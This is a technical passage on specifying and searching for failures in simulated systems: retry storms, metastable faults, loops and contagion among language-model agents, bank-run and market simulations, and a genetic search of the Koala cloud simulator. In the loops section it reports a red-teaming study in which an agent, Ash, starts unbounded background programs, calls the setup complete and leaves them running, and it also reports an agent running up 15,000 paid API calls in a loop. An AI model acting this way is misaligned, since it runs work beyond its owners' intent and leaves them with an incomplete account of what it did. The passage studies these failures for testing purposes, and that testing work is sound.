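| Run | Goodput at minutes 0 to 5 | Always above g | Returns within T | Returns and stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dip | 40, 190, 280, 280, 280, 280 | −210 | 30 | 30 |
| Oscillation | 0, 280, 0, 280, 0, 280 | −250 | 30 | −250 |
| Slow recovery | 0, 0, 0, 120, 260, 280 | −250 | −130 | −130 |
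| Retry storm | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −250 | −250 | −250 |

Only the last version accepts the short dip and rejects the other three.

The threshold g determines how much lasting damage counts as a failure. A server stuck at a goodput of 200 has failed if g is 250 but not if g is 150. A fixed g works only if demand returns to a fixed level. If the falsifier may also lower demand to 100, even a healthy server violates the formula, because goodput cannot exceed 100. Setting g to a share of new requests, such as 90%, avoids this. Another option is to count the users who go without service, which is the objective in a search of a cloud simulator discussed below.

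To distinguish a loop from a slow recovery, T has to be longer than the time an ordinary backlog needs to clear, which depends on the largest trigger the tester allows. After the spike of 10,000 requests, any T below 470 seconds would flag a server whose clients never retry. If the server refuses new requests once 600 are waiting, that minimum drops to 15 seconds. The tester can check a suspected loop by repeating the run with retries switched off. If goodput then recovers within T, the retries caused the failure. A very long T slows testing, because every simulation must continue for T + W after the trigger. It can also cause the test to miss real failures, such as an incident in Huang and colleagues' survey that lasted about ten minutes.

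W determines how long a recovery must last to count. The oscillating run counts as recovered when W is zero but not when W is two minutes. Even with W at two minutes, a system that relapses every hour would still count as recovered.

The formula can be used to detect a storm, but it gives little indication of how close a run came to one. In the example, spikes of one, two and three seconds all leave goodput at 280 afterwards and score 30, while a slightly longer spike scores −250. Over those three shorter spikes, the peak queue length rises from 100 to 200 to 300, and the time the queue takes to empty rises from 5 to 10 to 15 seconds. Either measure can guide the search, as the excess catch did in the fishery.

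### Computing the time to recovery

For some systems, a tester can calculate recovery times without simulating every case. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that can handle an average of 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a response before retrying, up to three times. In one simulation, demand rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, and the queue has not emptied ten minutes after demand returns to 9.5.

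Their model reduces the whole system to two numbers: u, the requests at the server, and v, the requests that have failed and are waiting for a retry, which they call the *orbit*. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, meaning that it jumps from state to state at random moments, at rates that depend only on the current state. With the settings above, the rates are:

| Event | Effect | Rate per second |
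|---|---|---|
| A new request arrives | u rises by 1; v also rises by 1 if the request will time out | 9.5 |
| The server finishes a request | u falls by 1 | 10 |
| A client retries | u rises by 1; v falls by 1 if the retry will succeed | v/12 |
| A client gives up for good | v falls by 1 | v/36 |

A request's chance of timing out depends on how many requests are ahead of it in the queue. The server finishes about 90 requests in nine seconds, so a request behind 90 others has roughly an even chance of being answered in time.

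These rates are enough to find the tipping point by hand. The queue gains 9.5 + v/12 requests per second and loses 10, so it tends to grow once more than six requests are in the orbit. Keeping six there takes a timeout rate of about 7%, which the server reaches with about 75 requests in the queue. Alvaro and colleagues' own calculation agrees: the expected recovery time turns sharply upwards once the server allows queues of about 75 or more. (Elsewhere, their paper puts the critical length at anything from 65 to 100.)

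They compute three things from the model. A plot of arrows shows in which direction the system tends to move from each combination of u and v, and takes milliseconds to produce. A system of linear equations gives the expected time from a full queue back to an average one. The third is a formal test for metastability. Let D contain the states between which the system might get stuck, here an empty system and a full one, and let |S| be the number of all states. The system is metastable if

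|S| · (highest chance, from a state in D, of reaching another state in D before returning) ÷ (lowest chance, from a state outside D, of reaching D before returning)

is far below 1. In other words, the system soon ends up either empty or full, then returns to that state many times before it reaches the other.

The raw model drifted away from detailed simulations, so Alvaro and colleagues fitted it to 200 simulated runs, which changed the arrival rate to 9.43 per second and the timeout to 10.54 seconds. Varying one setting at a time, they found metastability at arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 per second and at timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds. Outside these ranges, the server either recovers from every spike or is always overloaded. Cutting demand to 8 per second after a spike should bring a quick recovery, because at that rate the queue grows only if more than 24 requests are in the orbit,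 and the model allows at most 20. A simulation confirmed the quick recovery.

In a second example, half a request per second arrived at the first of two servers in a row, and the second server had a capacity of 2.8 requests per second. From the arrows, the system at first looked stable. But it would take 10 million seconds, or almost four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. Alvaro and colleagues use this settling time as a stand-in for recovery time. A tester who assumed that only heavily loaded systems are at risk would not have searched there.

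They also prove that in their model a full queue is certain to drain eventually. A specification that counted only permanent collapse as failure would therefore never detect a failure here, so the definition of failure needs a finite T.

The method suits servers whose clients retry by fixed rules. Language-model agents may instead rephrase a request, try another supplier or ask a colleague, and no one knows in advance how often they will do each. This kind of model can help choose where a falsifier should start, but simulations that include the agents are needed to determine whether the failure occurs.

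### The objection to defining failure by its symptoms

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that such work starts from the symptoms of slow answers and low goodput, and so equates metastability with overload. They describe an incident on a large gaming platform that did not fit this view. A manager program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server failed to send its regular status message, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became overloaded and missed their messages. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake and were overloaded by the time they did. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed servers were available again.

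Each part of this system acted sensibly on its own, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues build their definition of a *metastable fault* on that. They give each component a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. A component's own actions never raise its potential. A server's potential might be the amount by which its queue exceeds what it can process in one step, and its clients' potential might be the number of unanswered requests above some limit. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each, while trying to reduce its own potential, can raise the next one's or stop it from falling. In a retry storm, clients burden the server with retries, and the server wastes its capacity on old requests while the clients' new ones wait.

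A *metastable failure* is a run in which outside conditions stay favourable, yet the potentials never all settle at zero. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a failure requires a fault. A fault does not always lead to a failure, because timing also matters. If clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server puts first-time requests ahead of retries, the cycle still exists but the storm dies out.

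Their definition of the failure is closer to the recovery formula than the objection suggests. "The potentials never all settle at zero" is the opposite of "eventually always good", which is the recovery formula without its time limits and with potentials in place of goodput. Applied to the number of active servers, the formula

eventually[0, T] always[0, W] (active servers ≥ minimum)

would have caught the gaming incident, while the same formula applied to goodput might have missed it. The objection is therefore a strong one against measuring only goodput, but not against judging a system by its behaviour. In an earlier definition, Farahbakhsh and colleagues avoided choosing a quantity by comparing two copies of a system, one of which had suffered a shock. If their outputs never stop differing, the system is metastable. This would not work directly for language-model agents, whose outputs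 differ between runs without any shock.

The fault, by contrast, specifies a cause, and a designer can look for it without simulating anything. If no cycle exists, metastable failure is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, which an unsuccessful search cannot establish. But a cycle that never leads to a failure also counts as a fault, and the check requires a suitable potential for every component. Nobody can guarantee that a language-model agent's own actions never make its situation worse, and agents with different owners do not reveal enough for others to check. Both approaches also depend on what the designer thought to model. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, the cycle ran through a processor's temperature. A failed air conditioner made a machine overheat, a safety program put it to sleep, and a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work.

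A natural approach for a failure search is to use suspected cycles to choose disturbances and the recovery formula to judge the trace. In the gaming system, checking which components can switch off which others would have suggested crashing several servers at once.

### Loops among language-model agents

A single agent can get stuck in a runaway loop on its own. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An agent that corrected accounting records encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. The account is third-hand, so the details deserve some caution.

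The trigger here never ended, because the bad value stayed in the ledger, and the recovery formula would not apply. A simpler one would, with time in seconds:

always (tool fails on a record → eventually[0, 60] (record corrected or person informed)).

The formula flags the run after a minute, by which time the agent would have made about 250 calls at its average rate. Because a record is either settled or not, the formula can't guide a search by showing which runs are closer to failure, but the number of calls per unsettled record could.

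Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, look for the cause of such loops in the agents' code. Their scanner searches for paths that can repeat a model call or another costly step with no effective limit, such as a maximum number of attempts. A condition like "continue until the model stops calling tools" does not count as a limit, because the model's output controls it. The scanner reported 74 cases among 6,549 projects, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common pattern was retries without a limit (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a maximum number of turns (14).

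The scan is quick and needs no simulated trigger, but it finds code that could loop without showing whether it ever has. It also misses agents that make no progress for reasons visible only in the content of their messages. It can miss loops between agents with different owners too, because each program may be properly limited, receiving a message, answering it and stopping.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a loop of this kind. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email, chat and file access misbehave. One researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That averages fewer than 300 tokens per hour, which would not have triggered an alarm for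 heavy traffic.

A repetition detector would probably have missed it too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, which flags a loop when an agent takes an identical action twice within a set number of steps. But Ash and Flux's conversation kept developing, and they even designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Other exchanges escalate. The Decoder, a news site, reprints a message in which one of two agents that ran a shop for the AI company Anthropic answers an "ultimate final recognition" with an "ultimate final confirmation".

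The recovery formula fits the case of Ash and Flux if falling silent takes the place of goodput:

always (last human message → eventually[0, T] always[0, W] (agent messages per hour ≤ 0)).

"Last human message" means no person writes for the next T + W. With T and W at one day each, the run counts as a failure after two days. The condition would also avoid a false alarm like the one *Agents of Chaos* reports from before the experiment. Two agents appeared to be stuck in a loop, and their owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The nine-day exchange is a borderline case of metastability, because the instruction to keep replying was still in force.

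A formula that requires agents to fall silent can miss runaway programs and flag legitimate work. When the researcher asked Ash to keep monitoring a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it listed the problems this would cause but left both programs running. An agent that then falls silent satisfies the formula even if its programs keep running. A tester could add that the number of running programs must return to its earlier level. Two agents that spend three days on a task their owners assigned would violate the formula without having failed. The protocol that Ash and Flux designed was also work of a sort, but no owner had asked for it. To measure goodput among agents, the simulator has to record who requested each piece of work and whether that person still wants it.

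## Mass contagion: counting the agents affected

In a contagion, an error, a rumour or a panic spreads from agent to agent. A runaway loop needs only two agents, but the damage from a contagion depends largely on how many agents it reaches. The tester therefore has to decide when an agent counts as affected and how many affected agents are too many.

### One formula inside another

*Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (Xu and Julius, 2016) separates these two decisions. Its language, CensusSTL, places one STL formula inside another. The *inner formula* φ describes a single agent, and n(φ, S, t) is the number of agents in a group S that satisfy φ at time step t. The *outer formula* is an STL statement about this number, built from comparisons such as n(φ, S) > c or n(φ, S) < c, where c is a whole number.

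In one example, at least three police officers should be present in a lobby for at least 20 minutes in every hour from 10 am to 2 pm. The inner formula describes one officer's task, "present for at least 20 minutes in every hour". The outer formula requires at least three officers to satisfy the inner formula throughout the four hours. They can be any three officers, because the logic treats the members of a group as interchangeable.

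For a false claim that circulates among 1,000 agents, a tester might write

always (n(repeats the claim, S) < 500).

The usual scoring rules apply to the outer formula, so its robustness is 500 minus the largest count in the run.

"Repeats the claim" needs a definition that a program can check. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) use agents' messages to separate those that received the claim without using it, those that assert it or pass it on as true, and those that explicitly reject it. Only agents that assert the claim or pass it on as true should count here, since a claim does little harm if no agent believes it.

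The formula also counts only the agents affected at the same moment. Suppose the claim reaches all 1,000 agents in a day, but each agent corrects itself within half an hour, so that no more than 50 repeat it at once. The run scores 450, although every agent was wrong at some point. Xu and Julius address a similar problem in an example where eight people carry furniture between two places. The formula for one round trip is true only at the moment the trip begins, so they put a backward-looking "eventually" in front of it, and a person then counts as working for the whole trip. Similarly, changing the inner formula to "has repeated the claim in the past 24 hours" raises the count of agents to 1,000 and lowers the score to −500.

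The group S can be part of the population. Ten affected agents out of 1,000 may be harmless unless they are the ten that approve payments, so those ten could have their own limit.

A count ignores how strongly each agent leans towards the claim. SwarmSTL, a related logic for groups of robots, uses averages instead. Yan and Julius (2020), in *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic*, define a *generalised moment* as

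(1/N) Σⱼ P(sⱼ),

where N is the number of agents, sⱼ is the state of agent j and P is any polynomial. A formula may then require that a weighted sum of such averages stay at or below a threshold. If P(s) is a robot's horizontal position, the average locates the centre of the swarm, and a formula can say that the robots drop their supplies only if the centre has reached a certain region within three seconds.

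If s is 1 for an affected agent and 0 for any other, the average of s is the share of agents affected. If s is each agent's confidence in the false claim, from 0 to 1, the average can rise before anyone repeats the claim, so a search can measure progress earlier. In a population of 1,000 agents, an average confidence of 0.3 could mean that 300 are fully convinced and the rest not at all, or that all 1,000 have a confidence of 0.3. Averaging s² as well distinguishes the two cases, because the result is 0.3 in the first and 0.09 in the second.

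### Why yes-or-no facts cannot express a rate

Linear temporal logic lacks STL's numerical thresholds, so a limit on a count must be built from true-or-false facts such as "agent A is affected". With three agents, "at most one is affected" becomes "not (A and B), and not (A and C), and not (B and C)". For "fewer than 500 of 1,000", the formula must rule out each of the roughly 10²⁹⁹ possible groups of 500. Other encodings are much shorter, but they still fix the population size in advance. If agents join and leave during a run, there is no fixed list of facts from which to build "fewer than half of those present".

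*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the same obstacle for rates over time. Expressing a limit on the false-positive rate in a moving window requires either a finite encoding or a richer language that can do arithmetic. *SaSTL* (2019), a logic for monitoring cities, adds such arithmetic and can state that pollution stays moderate on at least 90% of streets. *STL-GO* (2025) can count an agent's neighbours in several networks at once, but it can express a share only when the total is known beforehand.

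A falsifier can avoid the problem if the simulator adds the count or the share to the trace, as with other aggregate metrics.

### Small outbreaks look alike

Counting affected agents makes it clear whether a run has failed, but it gives the search little guidance while outbreaks are small. With a limit of 500, a run that reaches 3 agents scores 497 and one that reaches 9 scores 491. The second outbreak is three times as large, but the scores differ by only about 1% of the limit. A search that weighs scores against the value of exploring new regions would hardly favour the disturbance that caused the larger outbreak.

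A logarithmic scale helps with this. The logarithm of the ratio of the limit to the peak is 5.1 for the first run and 4.0 for the second, and it still reaches zero when the peak reaches the limit.

Chance makes it harder to compare disturbances. Suppose each affected agent affects 0.8 others on average under one disturbance and 0.95 under another, and that these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The outbreak never spreads beyond the first agent in 45% of runs under the first disturbance and 39% under the second, even though the second is far more dangerous. A falsifier that ran each disturbance once would therefore often rank the less dangerous one higher.

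### The reproduction number as an objective

The averages of 0.8 and 0.95 are examples of the *reproduction number* R, which epidemiologists use for diseases. It is the average number of agents that one affected agent goes on to affect directly, while nearly everyone else is still unaffected. In the simplest branching model, every new case behaves like the first and independently of the others. One case leads to R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the outbreak always dies out, and its average total size is

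1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

That is 5 agents at R = 0.8, 20 at R = 0.95 and 100 at R = 0.99.

A falsifier can minimise 1 − R, which is positive while outbreaks die out by themselves and zero at the tipping point. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers this score by three-quarters, from 0.2 to 0.05. The same change lowers the average score only from 495 to 480 with a formula that counts every agent ever affected.

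A tester can estimate R from traces in two ways. The first is to plant the error in one agent, count the agents that adopt it directly from that agent, stop the run there, and average the counts over many runs. The second is to let outbreaks finish and divide the number of cases that came from another case by the total number of cases. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* notes that every case except the initial ones must come from another case. If 100 outbreaks with one initial case each reach 500 agents in total, 400 of those cases came from another agent, so R is about 400/500 = 0.8.

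Under this model, the average outbreak size would rank disturbances in the same order as R, but the falsifier can estimate R from one generation, without simulating the whole cascade. These estimates still vary by chance. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, telling an R of 0.8 from an R of 0.95 with reasonable confidence takes about 300 one-generation runs of each disturbance.

Like over-usage in the fishery, R should be used to guide the search, not to determine whether a run has failed. If a disturbance plants the error in 60 agents at once and R is 0.9, the average outbreak reaches 600 agents even though R never exceeds 1.

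### Where the branching model breaks down

Above R = 1, the formula for the average size no longer applies, but an outbreak can still end by chance. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability of this as 1/Rⁿ for n initial cases. At R = 1.2, five outbreaks in six die out if they start from one agent, and about two in five if they start from five agents. A falsifier that runs a disturbance starting from one agent only once will therefore probably record it as safe. The specification can instead limit the probability of a large outbreak, for example by requiring that outbreaks exceed 500 agents in fewer than 1% of runs. Kekatos and colleagues propose properties of this form for rumours on social platforms and found no work that had verified one for an intervention such as warning people in advance.

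The model also assumes that unaffected agents never run out. Niu and colleagues tested how far a false claim travelled among six grok-4.3 agents, each of which could receive reports from two, four or all five of the others. The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, and the experimenters planted the false answer in one agent. Each agent had a correct private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and any false report from another agent had a stated reliability of 0.80.

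| Neighbours per agent | Average number who adopted the claim directly | Share of the other five who ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

The middle column covers all 36 questions, and the last covers the 12 for which the experimenters let the cascade finish. In the fully connected group, the claim stopped spreading after one generation, although an estimate of R = 1.667 suggests explosive growth. The agents trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions, so only the two with private sources below 0.80 could ever adopt the claim. More links exposed those two sooner, and after that no other agent could adopt it. The experiment confirms that extra links can raise R, but it measures how well the model follows a stated rule, not how readily agents believe one another's mistakes in ordinary work.

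Agents that yield to a majority break the assumption of independence. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe how pressure to conform grows with the number of agents that already agree, and they recommend measuring how many must agree before an agent abandons a correct answer. If it takes three neighbours, a single affected agent converts no others and the estimate of R is zero, yet a small cluster could convert the whole population. A tester who suspects this should vary the number of initial cases and place some of them next to one another.

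When agents differ in how many others they reach, a plain average over agents can also be misleading. Niu and colleagues tabulate how many cases each agent causes in each other agent and use the table's largest eigenvalue as R, much as Grigat and Caccioli did for losses between banks.

Even a correct R does not determine how often outbreaks occur. In a separate simulation without language models, Niu and colleagues ran 32 agents 500 times per setting and counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven agents had asserted the claim. When exposure per link was fixed, raising the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with outbreaks from 4.6% to 19.6%, with no sharp jump at R = 1. When each sender's exposure was instead fixed in total and divided among its neighbours, R stayed at 1.20 for one set of agents, but the share of runs with outbreaks still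 varied between 15.8% and 28.2% as the number of neighbours changed. Whether a falsifier can cause a contagion by adding links therefore depends on whether agents send more messages in total or divide the same number among more recipients.

Agents that never communicate satisfy a limit on affected agents, just as agents that never fish satisfy a specification that only protects the fish. Niu and colleagues therefore also require the agents to be useful. If each agent is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. In one of their settings, networks in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbours meet this target and keep R below 1. When agents are twice as likely to adopt a false claim, no network meets both requirements.

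### Spread and common cause

Many agents can also fail together without affecting one another. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report gives the example of five fraud-detection agents built on the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, and all five agents approve the transactions. Each agent would have made the same mistake alone, so their agreement is not the confirmation it appears to be.

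The count cannot separate this from a contagion. Here are three invented disturbances for 1,000 agents, each run once with messages between the agents and once without:

| Disturbance | Affected with messages | Affected without messages | Robustness with a limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent receives a false claim and others repeat it | 600 | 1 | −100 |
| All agents read a document that misleads 600 of them | 600 | 600 | −100 |
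| All agents read a document that misleads 100, who persuade others | 600 | 100 | −100 |

The score is the same in all three rows, but the remedies differ. Limiting messages would help in the first row but not in the second, where the agents need different models or a different source. R will also be wrong if the tester miscounts the initial cases. In the second row, all 600 cases were initial and nothing spread, so R is zero. Counting only one of them as initial gives R = 599/600.

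The number of agents affected in the second run, which has no messages, measures the common cause. The difference between the two runs' counts measures spread between agents. The simulator can record both counts in one trace, so an outer formula can limit either. A record of who received the claim from whom, and when, provides a further check, because an agent that had received no message from an affected agent beforehand cannot have picked up the claim from one.

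When the simulator blocks messages, agents that need them to do their work may fail for other reasons, so it can be better to replace only the messages that carry the error. The comparison can also give a negative difference if agents correct one another's mistakes. And agents can influence each other without messages, for instance through prices.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) report both kinds of failure in a simulated stock market. They first recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled the market with agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, because all the sell orders arrived within one decision cycle. Each agent was reacting to the headline and would have sold even if the others had not. Another test replaced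 the false news with a price shock the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The shock lowered the price by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that sold when prices fell. Here each sale lowered the price that the other agents saw, so the selling spread from agent to agent through the price. To tell the two kinds of failure apart in a simulation, a tester would have to show each agent prices from a run in which the others did not trade.

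When agents fail from a common cause, the number affected can jump from zero to 400 in one step, leaving a search no smaller outbreaks to build on. The tester can instead give the same input to each agent separately and use the share that fails as the objective. These tests take little compute because the agents don't need to interact. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but caution that two differently worded answers may contain the same mistake. Models can be very similar. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten forecasting models were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

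### Cutting the links between depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* studies a panic by switching off connections. It simulates three banks with 50 depositors each. Two of the banks are modelled on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, and the third on a safer regional bank. In each round, a depositor sees the bank's accounts, a figure for its default risk, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round, and recent posts by the depositor's contacts. The language model GPT-4.1 mini then decides whether the depositor withdraws or stays, and may write a post as that depositor.

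The rule for closing a bank is close to an outer formula. First Republic fails once depositors have withdrawn more than 35% of its deposits. Since all 50 start with equal amounts, this is roughly

always (n(has withdrawn, First Republic) ≤ 17).

In one full run with language-model depositors, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. Ruaño and Rajan also ran 245 combinations of settings 20 times each. SVB's troubles followed a script, so the interesting outcome is how often First Republic failed as well:

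| Connections switched on | First Republic failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Spillover of bad news only | 1 |
| Contacts within each bank only | 1 |
| Links between the two banks' depositors only | 4 |
| Links between banks and contacts within them | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

First Republic never failed with all the connections switched off, so its failures in the other rows depended on the connections. It failed much more often with connections combined than their separate effects suggest, so a falsifier that tried one connection at a time would have found few failures. The last increase, from 13 failures to 17, is small enough to be chance.

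Unlike the other connections, "spillover" is a rule in the simulator that raises First Republic's risk figure when SVB is in trouble. All of First Republic's depositors see that figure, so it acts more like a common cause than a rumour passed between them. When the other connections were on, First Republic went from surviving most runs to failing most runs at a spillover rate of about 0.10. Near that rate, it often lost 20–25% of its deposits and then stabilised. A falsifier could use these partial losses, because the withdrawal count gets closer to the limit before the bank starts to fail regularly.

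The results are less informative about how language models panic. Replacing the model with a fixed formula gave the same tipping point, which suggests that the simulator's rules produce it. The paper's standard prompt also tells depositors that they are more likely to withdraw if their contacts sound worried or if many people withdrew in the last round. To test whether agents would spread a panic unprompted, a tester would need to remove those sentences and run the comparison again.

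## Lost service: a genetic search of a cloud simulator

The study of bank runs covered 245 combinations of settings, few enough to run them all. With many more settings, a tester needs an optimiser to choose which combinations to run. *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios* (Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2013) used one on Koala, a simulated cloud-computing service at NIST, the US standards institute. The search objective was a single number for the whole system, the share of arriving users who never got service, rather than a formula.

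### The simulator and its objective

Koala's users rent *virtual machines*, which are software computers that share physical ones. A user requests several at once, and a program called the cloud controller looks for a cluster of physical computers with enough room. If there is none, the user retries during the day and returns the next day. After too many days without success, the user gives up. The objective, which the search maximises, is

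unserved share = users who give up ÷ users who arrive.

Mills and colleagues point out that a search based on temporal logic needs a precise statement of the desired behaviour, while theirs needs only this measure. As with other aggregate metrics, no particular value marks the start of a failure, so the search does not stop at a first violation. This was useful because their method of finding causes needs thousands of bad runs.

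The search varied 129 parameters. Of these, 34 describe the users, 49 the programs that allocate machines, and 46 the physical computers and the network. With about six possible values each, they allow roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, which the paper calls scenarios.

A *genetic algorithm* chose the scenarios. It represents each one as a string of 334 bits and works on a population of 200 strings:

1. The simulator runs each scenario and reports its unserved share.
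2. The algorithm keeps the 16 scenarios with the highest shares unchanged.
3. It fills the other 184 places by pairing up strings, favouring those with high shares, and swapping sections between them.
4. It flips a few bits at random, and flips more of them when the scores in the population become similar.

Each round is called a *generation*. Every 200 generations, the algorithm replaces all but the 16 best strings with random ones so that it doesn't spend the whole search in one region.

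### Recovering a known failure

The first search tested whether the method could find a failure the team already knew about. If a message gets lost, the controller may assign machines to a user who never hears about them. The user asks again and receives other machines, while the first ones stay reserved but unused. Unless they are removed, these *orphans* accumulate until the cloud is full. Koala has procedures that remove orphans, and a simulated administrator who removes any leftover ones by hand. Four of the 129 parameters could switch off these procedures or the administrator.

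Random scenarios left about 20% of users unserved on average. By generation 7, the search had found scenarios that left 82% unserved, and the rest of its 500 generations raised the maximum only to 83%. Of all 100,000 scenarios, 84% left at least half of the users unserved. That share is high because the search kept returning to bad regions, so it doesn't measure the cloud's reliability. At most about 40% of the random scenarios can have left half of the users unserved, since their average was 20%.

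Only about 8% of the scenarios were duplicates, but two different scenarios can still be the same failure if they share a cause and differ only in settings that have no effect.

The search took 30 days, because each generation had to wait for its slowest run and a run could last up to 90 minutes. The team also spent considerable effort on preparation. Koala had run reliably for years, but it crashed often when random settings made it execute code that had never been run before. A tester has to fix such crashes first, or the search may reveal more about the simulator than about the system it represents.

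### Reading causes out of the runs

A list of 100,000 scores does not explain why users went without service. Mills and colleagues therefore compared a bad group of runs, with more than 70% of users unserved, and a good group, with less than 15% unserved. For each value of each parameter, they calculated

D = share of bad runs with the value − share of good runs with the value.

A value with a large positive D is a suspected cause of failure. One with a large negative D may protect the system.

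Most of the 684 values had a D close to zero. The highest D, 0.58, was for switching off orphan control for newly assigned machines, the known failure. The lowest, −0.58, was for switching it on. These are one finding, because the setting has only two values, whose D scores are always equal and opposite.

The second-highest value, at 0.42, was an average *request timeout* of 30 seconds, which was new to the team. The request timeout is how long a user waits for a reply. If the controller replies after that, the effect is the same as a lost message, and the machines become orphans.

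The weakness of D is that it considers one value at a time. Suppose settings A and B are each switched on in half of all runs, independently of each other:

| The system fails if | Failed runs with A on | Good runs with A on | D for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both on | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| At least one of them is on | 67% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Exactly one of them is on | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The result for B is the same. The first two rows have identical scores, but switching off either setting is enough to repair the first, while the second requires switching off both. In the third row, D misses the cause.

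Because a genetic search copies long sections of its strings, a harmless value can become common among bad runs if it happens to be in the same string as a harmful one. To check a suspected cause, a tester can change that value alone and run the scenario again.

### Searching again without the known failure

Left alone, a search may keep finding the same failure. For the second search, Mills and colleagues kept the orphan controls and the administrator switched on in every scenario. For the third, they changed the ranges of some parameters. This raised the shortest average timeout from 30 to 90 seconds and the smallest clusters from 200 to 600 computers. The fourth search used the same ranges as the third but looked for scenarios with few unserved users. Mills (2016), in *Combining Genetic Algorithms & Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios*, a set of seminar slides, gives the duration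 of each search:

| Search | Generations | Days | Highest unserved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orphan controls may be off | 500 | 30 | 83% |
| 2. Orphan controls always on | 205 | 14 | 82% |
| 3. Changed ranges | 209 | 16 | 77% |
| 4. Same ranges, seeking good service | 205 | 14 | (minimised) |

The second search found scenarios almost as bad as the first, and the 30-second timeout now had the highest D, at 0.48. Short timeouts can therefore cause severe failures even with the orphan controls on, so repairing the known fault would not have been enough. The controls work over hours, and short timeouts can create orphans faster than that. Long distances and slow network connections made the problem worse. A 120-second timeout was the value most characteristic of good runs.

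In the third search, the new minimums of 90 seconds and 600 computers also turned up as causes. A failure search tends to push settings to the edge of their range, so a "too short" timeout may only be the shortest one the tester allowed. The values that went with good service are more informative. Timeouts had to average at least 120 seconds, and clusters needed at least 800 computers to avoid overload.

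The third search also found problems that the stronger failures may have hidden earlier. In one, 28% of the physical computers had an older 32-bit design, but all the users' programs needed 64-bit machines. In another, administrators took 15 minutes for each operation but needed to finish in five.

The fourth search corrected an imbalance between good and bad runs. Each of the first three had produced more than 10,000 bad runs but fewer than 1,000 good ones, which made the good group's percentages less reliable. Combining the third and fourth searches gave 14,601 bad runs and 42,253 good ones. The main findings held, although a few values that stood out in the third search, such as the longest network delay per hop, were no longer labelled as outliers.

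Excluding a known failure assumes that somebody will prevent it. If an operator later switches off orphan control to save money, the second search gives no assurance about that system. Fixing a setting also excludes from the search any other failure that depends on it, including undiscovered ones.

### Are impatient users a design flaw?

All three failure searches also flagged users who rest only briefly before trying again. In the first two, the flagged settings give an average rest of eight hours. Mills and colleagues call these users impatient, while Mills calls them "too persistent" in a set of slides. Both descriptions fit, because users who retry more often use up their attempts and give up sooner.

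Giving up sooner raises the unserved share even if the cloud works exactly as well as before. In Koala, every user who leaves returns as a new arrival, whether or not they got their machines. Suppose that 300 users are always waiting and the cloud has room for 100 of them each week:

| Users | Served per week | Give up per week | Unserved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Impatient | 100 | 300 | 75% |

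The cloud serves the same number of users in both rows. The share more than doubles because the same people leave and return more often, and each departure counts as another unserved user.

This makes impatience look largely like an easy way to raise the number. The third search supports that reading. The settings it flagged amount to a rest of nearly eleven hours, so what counted as impatient had shifted with the range. Some of the effect may still be real, because frequent retries give the controllers more work. A tester could check by repeating the bad runs with patient users and comparing how many users the cloud serves per week.

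Short timeouts, by contrast, fill the cloud with machines that nobody is using, so fewer users can get service. This is a flaw in how the cloud and its users communicate, and a designer can address it, for example by ensuring that users wait long enough for a reply.

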